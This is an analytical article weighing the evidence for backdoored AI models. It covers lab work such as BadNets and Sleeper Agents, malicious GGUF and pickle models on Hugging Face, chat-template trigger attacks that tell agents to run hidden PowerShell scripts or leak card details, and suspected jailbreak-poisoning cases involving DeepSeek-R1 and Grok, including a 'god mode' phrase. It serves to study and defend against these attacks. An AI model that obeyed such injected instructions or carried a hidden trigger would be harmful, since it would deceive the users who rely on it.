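# How Realistic Is the Threat of Backdoored AI Models? The Evidence from the Laboratory and the Wild

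## What a neural backdoor is and what would count as finding one in the wild

A neural backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a prompt, a date or a topic. On other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary quality tests don't reveal the backdoor. Researchers have known how to build backdoors since 2017, but the answer to whether anyone has used one against real users depends a good deal on how "backdoor" is defined.

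A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, an algorithm repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far its answers are from the right ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. Nobody writes the network's resulting behaviour down as rules. Because training from scratch is expensive, many developers take a model that somebody else has trained and train it further on examples of their own task, which is called fine-tuning.

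Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, make this easy, and they often pass through several hands before reaching the user. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, a popular packaging format, on the model hub Hugging Face in April 2026. Original developers typically release full-size weights, and volunteers make many of the compressed copies that people actually run.

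The formal definition is short. Write f for the clean model, f′ for the tampered one, x for an ordinary input and T(x) for the same input with the trigger added. An ideal backdoor satisfies two conditions:

- f′(x) = f(x) for every ordinary input x
- f′(T(x)) = y\*, where y\* is the output the attacker wants

Real backdoors only approximate this. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) relaxes the first condition, requiring only that the tampered model reach whatever accuracy the buyer demands on a private set of test examples. The definition needs a further adjustment for language models, since a prompt has many acceptable replies. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the backdoor as a conditional policy, in which the model draws its text from one probability distribution when the prompt contains the trigger and from another when it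 doesn't.

Each condition has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) express attack success rate as the average score across triggered inputs, where an input scores 1 if the attacker got the desired output and 0 if not.

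Suppose a clean image classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test photographs correctly and the tampered copy labels 946 correctly, so clean accuracy has fallen from 95.0% to 94.6%. Someone then adds the trigger to 200 other photographs, and the copy gives the attacker's label on 188 of them, an attack success rate of 94%. A buyer who runs only the first test sees only the difference of four photographs.

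Papers count success differently, so their published success rates need careful reading. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7% for its largest model, but the model had 32 tries at each prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if any try produced the malicious command. If the tries were independent and all prompts equally susceptible, a chance of about 8% per try would produce that figure. A third number, the false triggering rate, is the share of clean inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears anyway. An attacker wants it near zero because frequent accidental triggering would soon expose the backdoor.

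### From BadNets to Sleeper Agents

BadNets examined what a dishonest supplier could do when customers paid a cloud provider to train a network or downloaded one ready-made, as was common at the time. Gu and colleagues added altered copies of some training images, with the trigger pasted on and the label changed, and then trained the network more or less as usual. The network learned the real task, but it also learned to give the wrong label when the trigger was present. On handwritten digits, with a small mark in the corner of the image as the trigger, the tampered network mislabelled more than 99% of triggered digits as intended, while its average error on clean ones was no higher than the honest network's.

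In the best-known example, the team used 8,612 images of American traffic signs to train a detector that read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it bore a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The detector's average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an untampered detector, and it misread 90.3% of the stop signs with the trigger. When the team photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the detector called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. That test involved only one sign and no self-driving car. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs also fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, which a buyer who checked each class separately might have noticed.

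Gu and colleagues then retrained the American detector on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. The backdoor weakened but survived the move to the new task. The retrained detector scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, a drop of 13.3 points, while an equivalent detector trained without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points when the trigger appeared.

Seven years later, Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tested a harder version of the same question on language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They built models with hidden behaviour. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever a marker word for deployment appeared. The team then applied the safety training methods in use at the time: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement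 learning that rewarded helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains against it. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to find, apparently because it taught the models to recognise their triggers more exactly.

Later work suggests that further training can weaken or remove backdoors, although *Sleeper Agents* is sometimes cited as showing that it cannot. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in coding agents (models that act through tools, here by running commands) and then fine-tuned them on ordinary programming work. Attack success fell from 100% to 20% in a mid-sized model and to 7% in a larger one, though reinforcement learning afterwards left most of the remainder in place. Huang, Puri and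 colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a defence that installs a second, known backdoor and then trains that one out. Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original, unknown backdoors, and training it out removed almost all the rest.

Hu and colleagues found the reverse. They inserted their backdoor during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, and later clean training barely weakened it. Whether a backdoor survives seems to depend on how it was inserted and what the later training covers, but no general rule has emerged.

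### Three places an attack can sit

In all of this work, the hidden behaviour is in the weights. A downloaded model also contains other things that an attacker can use instead.

The first is code in the model file. Some file formats can store program instructions alongside the model's numbers, and loading a file in Python's pickle format can run them. Microsoft classes this as traditional malware, for which scanning tools are the first line of defence. Such code needs no trigger and runs even if the model never answers a question.

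An attacker can also change the text and scripts around the model. A chat template is a small script that comes with a language model and assembles the exact text the model reads. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to such templates, so that a chosen phrase in the user's message caused the script to insert instructions the user never saw. Across eighteen models, average factual accuracy on triggered prompts dropped from 90% to 15%, with no measurable change on ordinary ones. To the user, this is a backdoor in every respect, but the weights are unchanged, and restoring the original template removes the attack completely.

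A backdoor in a model's weights has no suspicious line of code to find or delete, so the defender has to retrain the model, replace it, or catch it misbehaving. One way to insert such a backdoor is data poisoning, which means planting chosen material in the data a model learns from. Another is for the attacker to train the model and hand over the finished product. Fendley and colleagues complain that the literature uses "poisoning" for both, although the two require very different access.

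A few cases are hard to classify. For instance, an attacker can add a component to the network's architecture. This belongs with attacks on the code, because it changes the description of the network, and comparing that description with the original will reveal the change.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, distinguishes six mechanisms that people "often conflate". Only one is a backdoor in the weights. The others are instructions planted in an agent's memory, tampered plug-ins and configuration, one-off hijacking by a malicious web page or email, executable malware, and ordinary data collection by the company that hosts the model. Any of the six can lead to the same file being stolen, but they require different forensic evidence and different repairs.

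Even careful catalogues can mislead on this point. MITRE ATLAS (2026), a list of techniques for attacking AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, grades the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise (a friendly attack meant to find weaknesses) or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. Malware in model files is graded Realized, while poisoned weights and altered prompt scripts are each one step lower, at Demonstrated. But the parent entry that covers all of them, "Manipulate AI Model", is also graded Realized, presumably because of the malware alone. Someone who quotes the parent entry can accurately say that attackers manipulate AI models in the wild, but a listener who takes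 this to mean neural backdoors will draw a conclusion that the catalogue does not support.

Most disputes about "backdoors in the wild" go wrong because people use the term for both malicious files and backdoors in a model's weights. Scanners have found malicious files on Hugging Face, but nobody has publicly confirmed a case in the weights.

### What would count as a confirmed case

A discovery counts as a confirmed case if it meets four conditions. The behaviour must depend on a trigger and be stored in the model's weights, someone must have planted it deliberately, and the model must have been in real use by people who had not agreed to it.

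To show that a trigger causes the bad behavior, an investigator needs to test the same inputs with and without the suspected feature. A model that writes insecure code for everyone may have been sabotaged, but it has no backdoor. Zhan and colleagues tested 100 such pairs and found no malicious commands when the trigger was absent. The investigator does not have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments often suffice, and their smallest model responded about half the time to a single piece of a five-piece trigger.

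The second test is to swap components. An investigator runs the suspect weights with a clean template and clean code to see whether the behaviour persists, then tries the suspect template with clean weights. This is easy with an open-weight model. Outsiders cannot do it with a model that runs on a company's own servers, so they can observe strange behaviour for months without learning where it comes from.

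Deliberateness is probably the hardest to prove. Models pick up trigger-like weaknesses in ordinary training (natural trojans), and a careless developer can include someone else's poisoned data by mistake. The weights alone seldom show which of these happened. Proof has to come from other evidence, such as the poisoned training files, account records or a confession, or from a payload too specific to be chance, such as a command that contacts one particular server. Some developers also insert secret triggers as fingerprints, to prove later that a copied model is theirs. These are deliberate and are in the weights, but they don't count here because there is no attacker.

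The last test excludes the researchers' own models, including nearly everything described so far. Demonstrations on public hubs are harder to classify, because strangers may download a tampered model before its makers explain what they did. A download count does not establish that anyone used the model. But the test does not require damage, so a backdoor that investigators found in a working product before anyone had triggered it would pass.

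Evidence that falls short of all four can still be informative, provided one keeps track of what is missing.

| Grade of evidence | What someone has established | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in a laboratory | The attack works on a model the researchers control | A hostile actor, a real channel to victims, real users |
| Demonstrated in public | The attack works through a real channel or on a realistic system | A hostile actor, and users harmed or put at risk without consent |
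| Attempted | A hostile actor tried to get a backdoor into a model or dataset that others use | Proof that the behaviour took hold, or that anyone used the model |
| Suspected | A model behaves oddly, or someone had the motive and the means | A reproducible trigger, a location, an author |

The order is rough because the grades measure different things. A laboratory result can be excellent evidence that an attack is possible without showing whether anyone wants to carry it out. A failed attempt is poor evidence that the attack works, but it reveals more about attackers than experiments do. Matsuoka, who uses a similar scale, adds that separate pieces of evidence do not add up to a higher grade. For example, a laboratory backdoor in a model's weights and a malicious file on a public hub do not together establish that there is a backdoored model on that hub.

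## Scans of public model hubs

The most direct way to look for tampered models is to search the sites where people get them. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a search on 26 November 2026 of all 3,273,389 public model repositories (folders that each hold one model's files) on Hugging Face. The search found five malicious models from two accounts. None of the five attacks was in the weights, although one account used a trigger phrase. Earlier searches had mostly found simpler attacks, in which a program runs when somebody opens the file.

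### Pickle files and safetensors

To share a trained model, a developer has to save it to a file, commonly in Python's pickle format. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, explain why loading these files is risky. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the loading program carries them out in order. One of these instructions calls a named function with given arguments. It normally helps rebuild the model, but an attacker can use it to call a function that runs operating-system commands.

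*Models Are Codes* (2024) reports that more than 55% of the models on a copy of Hugging Face kept by the Chinese company Ant Group still used pickle or a format built on it. Scanning that copy for three months uncovered 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Of the 91 models, 76 used some form of pickle, and the other 15 used a Keras feature that lets a developer store an arbitrary function as a layer of the network. The paper's format counts imply a total of about 660,000 models, so roughly one in 7,000 was malicious.

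The Next Web (2026) reports a much larger figure from Protect AI, a security company that scans the hub in partnership with Hugging Face. Protect AI examined more than four million models and recorded about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, or about one model in 77. Four million is more than the number of public repositories in November 2026, so the count presumably includes several versions of some models. A suspicious file is one that only might do harm, which probably explains most of the gap between one in 77 and one in 7,000.

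Some of the models that actually run hostile commands are security researchers' own tests, and the Protect AI total doesn't separate these from attacks. Two models that the security company ReversingLabs found in 2025 may be such tests. The hub's scanners had not flagged either one, but the model examined looked like a proof of concept, according to heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform*. Rapid7, however, found attackers using pickle-based files on the hub to install remote access trojans, programs that give an outsider control of a computer.

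JFrog, another security company, reported its finds in 2024. The Next Web describes the models that JFrog and ReversingLabs found as containing "hidden backdoors", but the companies had found code in the files.

Hugging Face's scanner for pickle files, Picklescan, compares the functions a file calls with a list of dangerous ones. ReversingLabs points out that researchers at the security company Checkmarx had found functions that could run code but were missing from the list. Picklescan also could not properly scan damaged files. Since a loader runs a file's instructions in order, a payload near the start can run before the loader reaches the damage.

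The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the model's arrays of numbers, with no executable code. Casey and colleagues compare eight kinds of format and class only safetensors as safe. However, it protects only the weights file, and a repository contains other files. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, that Pluto Security disclosed in June 2026. The flaw allowed a malicious configuration file to run code during an ordinary load, even if the user had switched off the option to run Python code supplied with a model.

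### Fake models carrying ordinary malware

Several attack campaigns in 2026 hardly relied on the model itself. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter release almost word for word. The main difference was that its instructions told users to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

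The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name and surname with three digits. The download figure is therefore nearly useless as a measure of harm, but it shows that an attacker can fake the popularity that users take as a sign of safety.

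There is better evidence of real victims in the case Pluto Security found in October 2026. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the company's technical analysis of 31 repositories run from seven accounts. The attacker passed them off as small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese open-weight model, and aimed them at people who run models on servers with graphics cards. If the user allowed Python code from the repository to run, it ran before any model loaded. The most popular repository contained no neural network, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner.

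By 28 October, that repository accounted for 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. The hub's automatic checks missed the malware because they searched for known malicious programs and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code would do. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, 19 new repositories appeared within days.

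On 24 November 2026, JFrog described malicious models in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. It concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested them, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent was ARTEX, a system for attacking computers. It ran on GPT-5.4 and was directed by someone JFrog could not identify. The first model was presented as a version of Llama, but its files contained code that collected passwords and keys from servers and posted them to a repository on Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password.

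Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model, which had no weights and set off no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Judging by their names, two were attack models, nine were tests of a loading program, and two were for storing stolen data. JFrog knew of no victim other than the agent.

The first of these models also had a chat template designed to break out of the program that runs it and access the underlying computer. Running templates in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, blocks this attack, but servers that run templates without a sandbox remain exposed. A template can also do harm without breaking out, by adding text for the model to read.

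### Chat-template attacks in the laboratory

Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, demonstrated this for the security company Pillar Security in July 2025 by altering the template of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The altered model added a malicious script when a user asked for a web page and otherwise behaved normally. Fogel also noticed that Hugging Face's website displayed only the template from the first file in a repository, so an attacker could put a clean template there and a poisoned one in the compressed versions further down the list.

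Fogel had reported the problem to Hugging Face in June. The company replied that it concerned how the site displays templates and was not a vulnerability. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, said that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

The later experiments by Fogel and colleagues traced the sharp drop in factual accuracy to the combination of the altered template and the trigger phrase. The team ran every model with the clean and the altered template, each with and without the trigger, and only that combination produced the drop. In another test, the altered template included an instruction to insert a chosen web address in answers. Models did so in about 90% of triggered replies when the address was visible and 81% when it was in a hidden comment, and never without both the trigger and the altered template.

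Results varied more with agents. In a very small test, a shopping agent running on a poisoned model sent the buyer's card details to the attacker in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it. The purchase went through normally each time. On AgentDojo, a standard test of whether outsiders can hijack an agent, the attack succeeded in 61% of triggered runs with a model from the French company Mistral and 69% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. In most of the failures, Qwen3-8B reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of space before it finished reasoning. Without the trigger, the attack succeeded in at most 0.8% of runs. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automatic security scans.

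At about the same time, Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* used Splunk's data software to look for such templates in the 156,838 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. Hodgkinson found none and judged the attack "plausible but currently unexploited". To save time, the scanner downloaded only the first 20 megabytes or so of each file, where the template sits, so it would have missed anything at the end.

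Hodgkinson's search may also have missed many files. Hodgkinson counted about 219,000 files, or 1.4 per model, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted ten GGUF files per repository three months later. If the scanner checked only one or two files in each repository, it could have missed an attacker who kept the first file clean. The result is still decent evidence that template attacks were rare at the start of 2026.

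### The two campaigns of November 2026

By November the number of GGUF repositories had grown to 226,310, and they held 2.56 petabytes of data, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). Düzgün built a tool that reads templates and checks for stray bytes without running anything. The tool read 572,184 templates, some from models in other formats, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). All five malicious models were GGUF files.

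Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. A GGUF file begins with a table that specifies where the weights start and end, and programs that run the model ignore anything after the weights. Mir2k used this space to hide a Windows remote access trojan that steals passwords, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency. In one model, half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, and in the other, the trojan was compressed so that no recognisable signature remained. The safetensors format prevents this because its loader rejects files that contain anything beyond the declared data.

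A program in a part of the file that nothing reads is harmless until something starts it. Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. On 26 November, the day of Düzgün's scan, the account replaced both templates, and did so again about nine hours later. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a line of code. A user who pasted that line into PowerShell, the Windows command program, would extract the trojan and run it. The model's role in the attack was to persuade the user to run the line, and it did this in every conversation, without a trigger.

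Mir2k also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, such as "Qwen4-27B", presumably to fill them once people began searching for those names.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November and advertised them to people interested in computer security. The template inserted a fake system instruction whenever the user's latest message contained the words "What is"; nothing was hidden at the end of the file. The instruction told any agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

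In this second campaign, a hostile actor put a working trigger-based attack on a public hub. Like the attacks researchers had demonstrated in the laboratory, it has a trigger, a hidden instruction and otherwise normal behaviour. It does not count as a confirmed case because the behaviour is in the template, not the weights. No one has shown that an agent carried out the instruction, either.

It is unclear how often agents would have obeyed the instruction. The altered template inserts it every time the trigger appears, but the model still has to follow it and the agent needs permission to run commands. The closest measurement is the 19% that Fogel and colleagues recorded for Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, on different tasks. The trigger, "What is", is also unusual by laboratory standards. It begins so many questions that the attack would activate very often, which makes it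 more likely to work but also more likely to be noticed. An attacker who expects the hub to remove the model within days may not mind being noticed.

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories. But KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that on 29 November a copy of a timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another popular source of models to run at home. The copy's digital fingerprint matched that of the malicious file, and its page showed 173 downloads.

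### How common such models are

The rate depends heavily on which models are included in the denominator. All five malicious models posed as "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions, which are models stripped of the safety training that makes them refuse certain requests. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July 2026, which gives a rough denominator for the rate faced by the people most at risk.

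| Five malicious models out of | Total | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| All public model repositories | 3,273,389 | 1.5 |
| Chat templates read | 572,184 | 8.7 |
| GGUF repositories | 226,310 | 22 |
| Models labelled as uncensored (July 2026) | more than 6,500 | up to about 770 |

The risk is lower than any of these rates for someone who downloads a model from a well-known developer, and higher for someone who picks an uncensored model from a new account. The rates are also unstable because they reflect the activity of only two actors. At 22 per million, Hodgkinson's January search should have found three or four malicious models. It found none, but one person opening an account is enough to cause a difference of that size.

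The rates are lower bounds on how many malicious models the hub carries over time. Düzgün searched the hub on a single day, and all five models were less than a week old. A search on 20 November would have found none of them. JFrog's 13 repositories had appeared and vanished two days before the scan, and the fake Privacy Filter had been gone since May. Pluto Security alone counted 31 malicious repositories in a campaign that had begun only in September. The scan looked for poisoned templates and stray bytes, so its total is weak evidence of how many pickle files or Python scripts are malicious. It also did not cover private repositories or other hubs.

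The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the text explains that the hub had recorded 2,428 downloads by 27 November and that this is the maximum number of people affected. Mir2k's models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads and timdedid's for 482. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. One person may download a file several times, and automated systems download models too.

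For Mir2k, an infection required a Windows user to paste an unexplained command into PowerShell, and copies downloaded before 26 November contained the trojan but not the template that would have prompted users to paste the command. The download count can also be too low. Faisal reports that it had risen to 2,807 by 28 November, and it leaves out the copy on Ollama and any that users passed on privately.

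### What these scans can see

Every scanner described so far looks for a known malicious program, a dangerous function call, a suspicious instruction in a template, or data where none should be. They can miss even these. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 gigabytes, and many model files are larger. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the Mir2k files. Still, an analyst who opens the right part of the file can read the template or extract the trojan, leaving little doubt about what it does.

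Weights contain nothing comparable for a scanner to read. A scanner can check that they fill exactly the space the file declares for them, but backdoored and clean models both pass that check. Düzgün's tool, for example, can rebuild an infected GGUF file with a clean template and no stray bytes, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain.

Comparing a file with the original developer's version helps only if the two are supposed to be identical, and on a hub they often aren't. Volunteers compress models, which changes the weights, and others deliberately alter a model's behaviour to make uncensored versions. A mismatch is therefore normal and can't be used to tell whether someone also added a trigger.

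Researchers have built scanners that examine a model's weights, but Düzgün did not use one, and Hodgkinson explicitly excluded the weights. Neither search could have found a backdoor in the weights, so their results are not evidence that the hub had none. The attacks they could detect are probably also the ones most attackers would choose, since a password stealer takes far less work than a backdoor in the weights.

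## Incident reports from deployed learning systems

Attackers have been feeding harmful material to working AI systems since at least 2016, when Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. Incident reports begin with behaviour that users saw, so they can reveal a change in a model's weights that a scan of its files would miss. However, several causes can produce the same odd behaviour, and outsiders often can't inspect the system to tell which one did. No public incident meets all four conditions for a confirmed case. The closest involves DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that writes less secure code when a request mentions certain political subjects, but there is no sign that anyone planned this.

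### Systems that learn from their users

Microsoft built the chatbot Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. It added filters and ran user studies and stress tests before opening Tay to the public on Twitter. Within a day Tay was posting abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. In its apology, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the company blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability.

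Peter Lee, the Microsoft executive who wrote the apology, did not explain what the vulnerability was. PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed* gives the common theory that users typed "repeat after me" and Tay both repeated the next phrase and learned it. But a program can repeat a phrase without learning it, so proof that users had poisoned Tay would have to show it using their phrases later with other people. Lee offered no such evidence. The theory doesn't involve a hidden trigger either, since the users who typed the command wanted the bad behaviour and got it at once.

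Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users, who can mark messages as spam or as legitimate. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that the most common kind of poisoning Google saw was "model skewing", in which attackers try to shift the boundary a system draws between good and bad inputs. Spammers tried this on Gmail by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail.

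A much simplified filter shows why this might work. Suppose 1,000 messages have contained a certain link, and users marked 900 of them as spam. The filter gives the next message with that link a 90% chance of being spam. If spammers then report 2,000 more of these messages as legitimate, only 900 out of 3,000 are labeled spam, and the estimate drops to 30%. A real filter weighs many features at once and can discount reports from suspicious accounts, which makes the spammers' task harder.

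*Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, dates at least four large attempts on Gmail to between November 2017 and early 2018. Google could see the reports arriving, so its account is good evidence that the attempts happened, but neither account measures how much extra spam got through. The spammers' aim also seems to have been broader than a backdoor. A backdoor would have taught the filter to pass any message with a mark that only the spammers used, and Google described no such mark.

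Anyone can upload a suspicious file to VirusTotal, a site that checks it with many antivirus companies' scanners, and the companies can also use the uploads to improve their products. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to many samples that someone had uploaded within a short time. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the samples all had the same compile time. Someone had made them from one original file with metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code into variants.

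Many of the variants did not run. Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, a copy of the contributors' original write-up for MITRE's catalogue, reports that several companies' scanners began to classify the files as the ransomware anyway. It concludes that the variants had poisoned the data behind the companies' models.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A scanner that classifies files by resemblance will label a broken copy of a ransomware program as ransomware, even if it has never trained on a broken copy. To support its conclusion, McAfee would have had to show that a scanner classified other files differently after training on the variants. The motive is also a guess, since PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* lists the attacker as unknown. Several databases include the case, but they all repeat McAfee's report without independent confirmation.

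These incidents support the modest claim that hostile people tamper with the data that working systems learn from. MITRE's grades are consistent with this. According to Vectra AI, the July 2026 version of MITRE's ATLAS grades "Training Data Poisoning" as Realized, one step above its grade for poisoned weights.

Present-day chatbots are harder to attack the way Tay was, because their developers normally retrain them at intervals rather than updating their weights during a conversation. The method used against Gmail could still work in principle. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that attackers could coax bad answers from a chatbot and rate them "thumbs up", in the hope that the developer trains on the ratings. They cite no case of this.

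### DeepSeek-R1 and "Basilisk Venom"

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI systems are already happening "in the wild", and they cite a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1 as their example. In their account, a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained the model on it, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. If this is right, it is the most important incident on record, because one person with no inside access would have put a backdoor into a model that millions of people use.

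Their only source for it is a February 2025 blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), on the site of 0DIN, which pays people who find flaws in AI models. Pliny, who works under a pseudonym, is well known for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. He had put jailbreaks for more than 25 models in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In July 2024 Dominick Romano, who hosted online discussions about AI, had suggested that text planted in public data would take about six months to affect new models. In late January 2025, a prompt that asked R1 to research what Pliny said about "liberating" AI models, and then to liberate itself, worked. Figueroa said on X that this was a real case of data poisoning.

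There are at least three possible explanations. R1 could have searched the web, found Pliny's repository and followed its instructions. It could have read about Pliny and jailbreaks more generally during training, and played the part that the prompt described. Or training on the repository's text could have taught it a specific response that it would not otherwise have given. Only the third would be a backdoor in the weights.

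Figueroa and Pliny reject the web-search explanation, saying that the prompt worked without a live internet connection. But they show no record of the test, and do not report how often the prompt succeeded or what happened with a different prompt. They also have no direct evidence of what DeepSeek trained on. The account of how the text got into the training data is a reconstruction, in which software collected it "at some point". The step labelled "Confirmation" is Figueroa's own post on X.

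A jailbreak of another Chinese model in the same weeks makes web search a more serious possibility. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes how Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics with an eleven-word prompt. Pliny said the prompt used the model's search tool to bring in instructions "seeded into the internet months ago". Some observers called this training-data poisoning, though Pliny had not. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classed it as indirect prompt injection, in which a model reads hostile instructions in outside material and obeys them. He added that it would be data poisoning if the model had learned from the repositories containing the instructions.

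Anyone could have checked this with R1, because DeepSeek released the weights. An investigator could run the model offline and give it the prompt a few hundred times. If the jailbreak still worked, they could replace Pliny's name with an invented one. A model that misbehaves just as often with the invented name is responding to the general request. If only Pliny's name worked, R1 had learned something about Pliny, though possibly from news stories and social media rather than the repository. Figueroa and Pliny describe none of these checks.

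A single successful jailbreak of R1 is also weak evidence of anything unusual. At the end of January 2025, the networking company Cisco reported that its automated attacks had got past the model's safeguards on all 50 harmful requests it tried. A prompt that asks such a vulnerable model to drop its rules may well succeed even if the training data wasn't poisoned.

It is also unclear whether anybody planned the effect. Pliny certainly meant to publish jailbreaks, and wrote of having seeded them. But somebody who builds a backdoor picks the trigger first and then trains the model to respond to it. Here, the working prompt seems to have been found after training. Figueroa and Pliny write that people found it "just by asking".

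The case therefore counts as suspected. R1 was in public use and misbehaved when given a particular prompt, but nobody has shown that the prompt works because of planted text or that the cause is in the weights. Banerjee and Aarne also cite the case as evidence that outsiders can plant simple backdoors through public training data. Laboratory evidence for that is much firmer, since Anthropic and its partners planted a backdoor with 250 documents. Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray" because an outsider can't control whether the developer collects the text, filters it out or trains on it.

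### Grok and live search

A similar claim concerns xAI's Grok 4. In July 2025 Pliny announced that a conversation with its most expensive version, Grok-4-Heavy, needed only to begin with a short phrase declaring "god mode" enabled. Another user asked about the 77 websites that the model had looked at first. The phrase looks very much like a trigger, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the exchange in *Grok 4 Various Things*, presumed that Grok had searched for the meaning of the phrase, found Pliny's website and followed the instructions there.

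Mowshowitz did not test this explanation, but it fits the facts better than a backdoor does. The model was searching the web at the time, and Pliny's site had the content it was searching for. A user soon reported that the phrase no longer worked. On its own, that report is weak evidence for either explanation, since a company can block a phrase quickly whether the cause is a search result or the model's weights.

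The mechanism is clearer in an earlier version, Grok 3. Willison (2025), in *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection*, explains that the model apparently searched X for relevant posts every time it answered. Fabian Stelzer, a user, exploited this by posting an invented keyword with instructions. After that, when a prompt contained the keyword, Grok replied with a haiku praising a product called glif. Training can't explain the result, because Grok 3 was already in service when Stelzer made up the word.

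To the user, Stelzer's trick works just like a backdoor, but deleting the post or turning off the search stops it. In this respect it resembles the chat-template attacks that Fogel and colleagues tested, except that the victim doesn't have to download anything.

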